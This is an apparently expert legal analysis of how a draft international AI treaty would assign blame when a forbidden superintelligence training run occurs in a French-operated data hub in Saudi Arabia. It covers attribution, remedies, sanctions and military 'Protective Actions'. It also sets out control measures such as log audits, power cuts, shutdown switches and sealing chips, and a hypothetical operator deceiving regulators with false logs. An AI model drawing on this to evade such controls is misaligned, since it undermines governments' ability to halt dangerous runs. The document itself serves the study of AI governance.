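Japan would do best to accuse France of failing to supervise the company, not of carrying out the run. Japan would have little hope of proving that the French government directed the company, but it could much more easily show that France had the power to demand the logs and didn't use it.

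France's best defence is to argue that it did not "permit" the breach, because it required advance reports, audited the operator and was deceived by false logs. International courts usually treat a duty to prevent private misconduct as a duty to make reasonable efforts, not to guarantee success. This defence would fail if France had never asked for a log. France might also argue that the hub was outside its jurisdiction, but it had signed an agreement to apply its law there.

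Saudi Arabia could not defend itself by claiming that the model was only a commercial chatbot. Under the definitions in Scher and colleagues' draft, any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A party must prevent such development anywhere within its borders, even in a data zone governed by another state's law.

Saudi Arabia would have more success arguing that it did not know. The electricity meter would have shown a busy data centre, as everyone expected. Saudi Arabia's position would be much worse if the employee had warned one of its ministries after 20 hours. Under Article IV, a party that discovers a forbidden run must report and halt it, and the ministry would have had 15 hours to get the power cut before the run passed the limit. A host that ignored such a warning would be in much the same position as Albania.

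Saudi Arabia might also plead force majeure, which excuses a state when something beyond its control makes an obligation impossible to meet. But a state cannot use this plea if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. Saudi Arabia had agreed to keep its officials out, so the plea would almost certainly fail.

Some descriptions of the Saudi draft law would help Japan. According to Pinsent Masons, nothing in the law is to be interpreted as prejudicing the kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. Japan could cite this clause as evidence that Saudi Arabia had kept the authority to intervene. The business news service EnterpriseAM says the operator of an Extended Hub manages it "in compliance with Saudi law", which would give the host even more authority. However, CMS lists the guest country's laws as the governing law. These last two descriptions are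 compatible if the operator has to follow the Saudi hub law and French law for nearly everything else.

Al Tamimi & Company write that operators are "fully responsible" for managing Extended Hubs. That responsibility would matter in a Saudi or French court, but it would not help either government in a dispute with Japan under the AI agreement. The operator is not a party to the agreement, and the two governments can't transfer their duties under it to a company by contract.

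France would therefore be easier to hold responsible in this scenario, unless Saudi Arabia had ignored a warning. In a Virtual Hub, by contrast, a Saudi company runs the machines and Saudi Arabia keeps the right to act against harm to other states, so it would struggle to argue that it had no authority.

### Remedies, and a way in for the host

Japan would not need to show that the run had harmed it. The International Law Commission's articles let any party to an agreement that protects a collective interest demand that a violation stop and that the responsible state promise not to repeat it. The responsible state must also restore the earlier situation if it can, which here would mean deleting the model. Deletion would be almost impossible to verify, because the operator could have copied the model to another country. Compensation covers only financial losses, so the state would owe none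 if the model had not yet done any damage.

Even a clear judgment can go unpaid for decades. In December 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947, and the two countries did not settle the matter until 1992.

The procedure in Scher and colleagues' draft is faster. A party accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then order extra monitoring, require the party to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger measures. But the run in the example takes less than five days. The procedure also provides for only one "Requested Party", so Japan would be wise to send its complaint to both governments.

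The council decides by consensus, so it could not find the United States in violation over an American hub unless the United States agreed. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, a majority would be enough.

The host may be able to respond with countermeasures, in which a state injured by a violation temporarily stops performing some of its own obligations to the state responsible. If France refused to admit inspectors after the run, Saudi Arabia could suspend its promise to keep people out of the hub and let the inspectors in. The commission's articles forbid countermeasures that violate diplomatic or consular premises, but a separate data centre is probably neither. Saudi Arabia would first have to call on France to comply and offer to negotiate, although it could take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Any countermeasure would also have to be proportionate.

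France would object that a promise of inviolability is worthless if the host can suspend it during a dispute. The hub agreement could prohibit the host from suspending inviolability as a countermeasure, and guest states will probably ask for that.

### A guest outside the agreement

Suppose Saudi Arabia has joined the AI agreement and France hasn't. France can't breach an obligation that doesn't bind it, so a forbidden run in its hub would not be a French violation. Japan therefore couldn't accuse Saudi Arabia of helping France commit a wrongful act. Saudi Arabia would answer only for its own duties as the host.

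Scher and colleagues would prevent this situation by keeping the chips away from states outside the agreement. Under Article I, only parties may "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. If France were outside the agreement, a Private Hub for its government would therefore be forbidden from the day it opened, and Japan would not have to wait for a training run or prove that one had happened. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version adds a presumption against selling or transferring AI chips to states outside the agreement.

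The rule is less clear for an Extended Hub. The drafters can't intend it literally, because it would then bar every private company from owning AI chips, since only states can be parties, and their notes allow data centres to stay in private hands. They presumably mean companies from states that have joined, but they don't specify how to decide where a company is from. If an American company owned and ran a Saudi hub under the law of Monaco, and only Monaco had not joined, the owner and the location would both satisfy the rule, but Monaco, whose courts could order the operator to produce its logs, would have no duties under the agreement.

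The parties could fix this by requiring hosts to accept only guest states that have joined the agreement. A host that wanted to keep an existing hub could instead take back legal authority over training there.

### A host outside the agreement

Suppose France has joined and Saudi Arabia hasn't. France would still be responsible for its own conduct and for the companies within its jurisdiction, even though the chips are abroad. Switzerland ran customs and immigration control in Liechtenstein under a 1923 treaty, and in 1977 the European Commission of Human Rights agreed to hear a complaint against Switzerland over its use of these powers. Liechtenstein had not yet joined the European Convention on Human Rights, but it had consented to the Swiss role, and the officers acted under Swiss law alone. The case supports holding France responsible for a Private Hub, but gives less support for doing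 so with an Extended Hub, because the Swiss officers were officials, not company employees.

Saudi Arabia would owe Japan nothing under the AI agreement. Even if Saudi Arabia knew about a French violation, the rule against helping another state commit a wrongful act would not apply, because the run would not have been wrongful if Saudi Arabia had carried it out itself. Under the Corfu Channel case, every state has a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights, but this duty protects only rights those states already have. It would be relevant if someone used the hub to attack Japan's power grid. Using the duty to enforce the training limit would impose the agreement on a state that had never accepted it.

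The draft doesn't clearly forbid such a hub. France, a party to the agreement, would own or operate the chips and might argue that moving them to its own hub was not a transfer to Saudi Arabia. But Saudi Arabia, which is outside the agreement, could later seize the 20,000 H100s. The draft lets its technical body refuse permission for the shipment, and the other parties would have good reason to want that.

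Taiwan's three-way safeguards agreement with the IAEA and the United States shows how a non-party to a treaty can still be inspected. Scher and colleagues write that Taiwan has also said several times that it considers itself bound by the NPT's principles. They suggest that it could make a similar declaration about an AI agreement and accept both routine and challenge inspections.

Saudi Arabia, the agency and the United States could sign the same kind of agreement for a hub. Saudi Arabia would then have obligations of its own, so it would commit a wrongful act if it refused to admit inspectors, even though it had not joined the main agreement. The United States could make inspections a condition of supplying the chips.

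Taiwan depended on the United States for nuclear fuel and for much of its security, and in 1988 American pressure led it to shut down a research reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons. A Gulf state that needs Nvidia's chips is in a roughly similar position. The model would work much less well without this leverage, for example with a host that could buy chips elsewhere.

### Sanctions on the guest, strikes on the host

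Other parties can aim sanctions at the state that broke the rules. They could restrict trade with France, freeze the operator's assets or refuse visas to its executives, without doing much harm to Saudi Arabia. The draft also mentions an appeal to the UN Security Council, but France could veto any action there.

If such measures fail, Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort. A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence could sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the party would have to limit harm to civilians, explain itself publicly, and stop once the threat was over. It would not need the Executive Council's permission, but the council would review the action. Because the council decides by consensus,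 it could not condemn an action by the United States or China unless that country agreed.

For an enclave, the state that broke the limit could be different from the state whose territory is attacked. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but those sites belonged to the country the attackers accused. A strike on the French hub would hit Saudi territory and could kill Saudi workers, even if Saudi Arabia knew nothing about the run.

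Parties to the draft promise not to treat a measured protective action as aggression and not to retaliate against it. The acting state could argue that Saudi Arabia, by joining, had consented to the action in advance. Saudi Arabia could reply that promising not to retaliate is different from inviting an air strike. Consent also excuses only acts that stay within its limits. If Saudi Arabia had not joined, it would not have made this promise.

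Without consent, a strike would be very hard to justify under existing law. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, though the draft claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because the threat is so large and fast. Countermeasures may not involve force. In the Corfu Channel case, the British navy swept the channel for mines three weeks after the explosions, without Albania's permission and partly to collect evidence. The Court held unanimously that this had violated Albania's sovereignty. Bombing a data centre would be even harder to defend than removing mines of the kind that had just killed British sailors.

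The host can also stop a run less destructively by cutting the power. If Saudi Arabia is willing to do this, a strike is unnecessary and, by the draft's own test, not allowed. An AI agreement could make this rule explicit by requiring the acting state to ask the host first and give it a few hours to respond. If the hub had its own generators, Saudi Arabia could stop fuel deliveries, though that would take longer. Scher and colleagues suggest in their notes on withdrawal that the United States and China could install switches to shut down each other's clusters permanently. The host could hold a similar switch for each hub.

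The threat of a strike might also lead host states to insist on inspections. A host has commercial reasons to leave a good tenant alone, but it would have a strong reason to want them if its own territory could be bombed for the tenant's violation.

### If the hub agreement ends during the dispute

Saudi Arabia might respond to the forbidden run by ending the hub agreement. The dispute might also give it grounds to do so, since the draft law lists the loss of diplomatic relations with the guest as one ground. Ending the agreement would not cancel France's responsibility, which depends on the obligations France had at the time of the run. It also would not excuse Saudi Arabia for ignoring a warning.

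It could, however, make the evidence harder to get. An Extended Hub would keep its privileges for as long as the bilateral agreement provided, so the operator might still be able to keep inspectors out. Customers could also move the forbidden model to another host with the rest of their data during the wind-down period. An AI agreement should therefore freeze the logs and stop models from leaving the hub as soon as a party makes a formal complaint.

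When the privileges ended, France would lose its legal authority over the building. The machines, on Saudi soil, would then be under Saudi law, and Saudi Arabia would be responsible for preventing forbidden runs on them. The company would still own the chips unless Saudi Arabia expropriated them, but it could not ship them home without 14 days' notice and approval, which Scher and colleagues' draft requires for any transfer.

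A host might exaggerate a violation so that it could end the agreement and try to keep the chips. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 20,000 H100s would cost about $625 million. The simplest safeguard would be to switch the chips off and have inspectors seal the racks until the dispute was over. One article of the draft lets the council require a state to relinquish hardware, but it doesn't specify who would receive it. The draft's withdrawal clause is more helpful because it allows chips to pass to "Executive Council-approved control". The parties could use the same arrangement for chips in a disputed hub.

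The withdrawal clause requires a departing state to remove or disable the clusters on "its territory". If Saudi Arabia left the AI agreement, it would have to remove or disable the French company's chips, even if France had done nothing wrong. If France left, the clause would cover its data centres at home but not the hub near Riyadh. Article I would then bar France from owning or operating the chips at the hub, but the withdrawal clause would not require anyone to remove or disable them.
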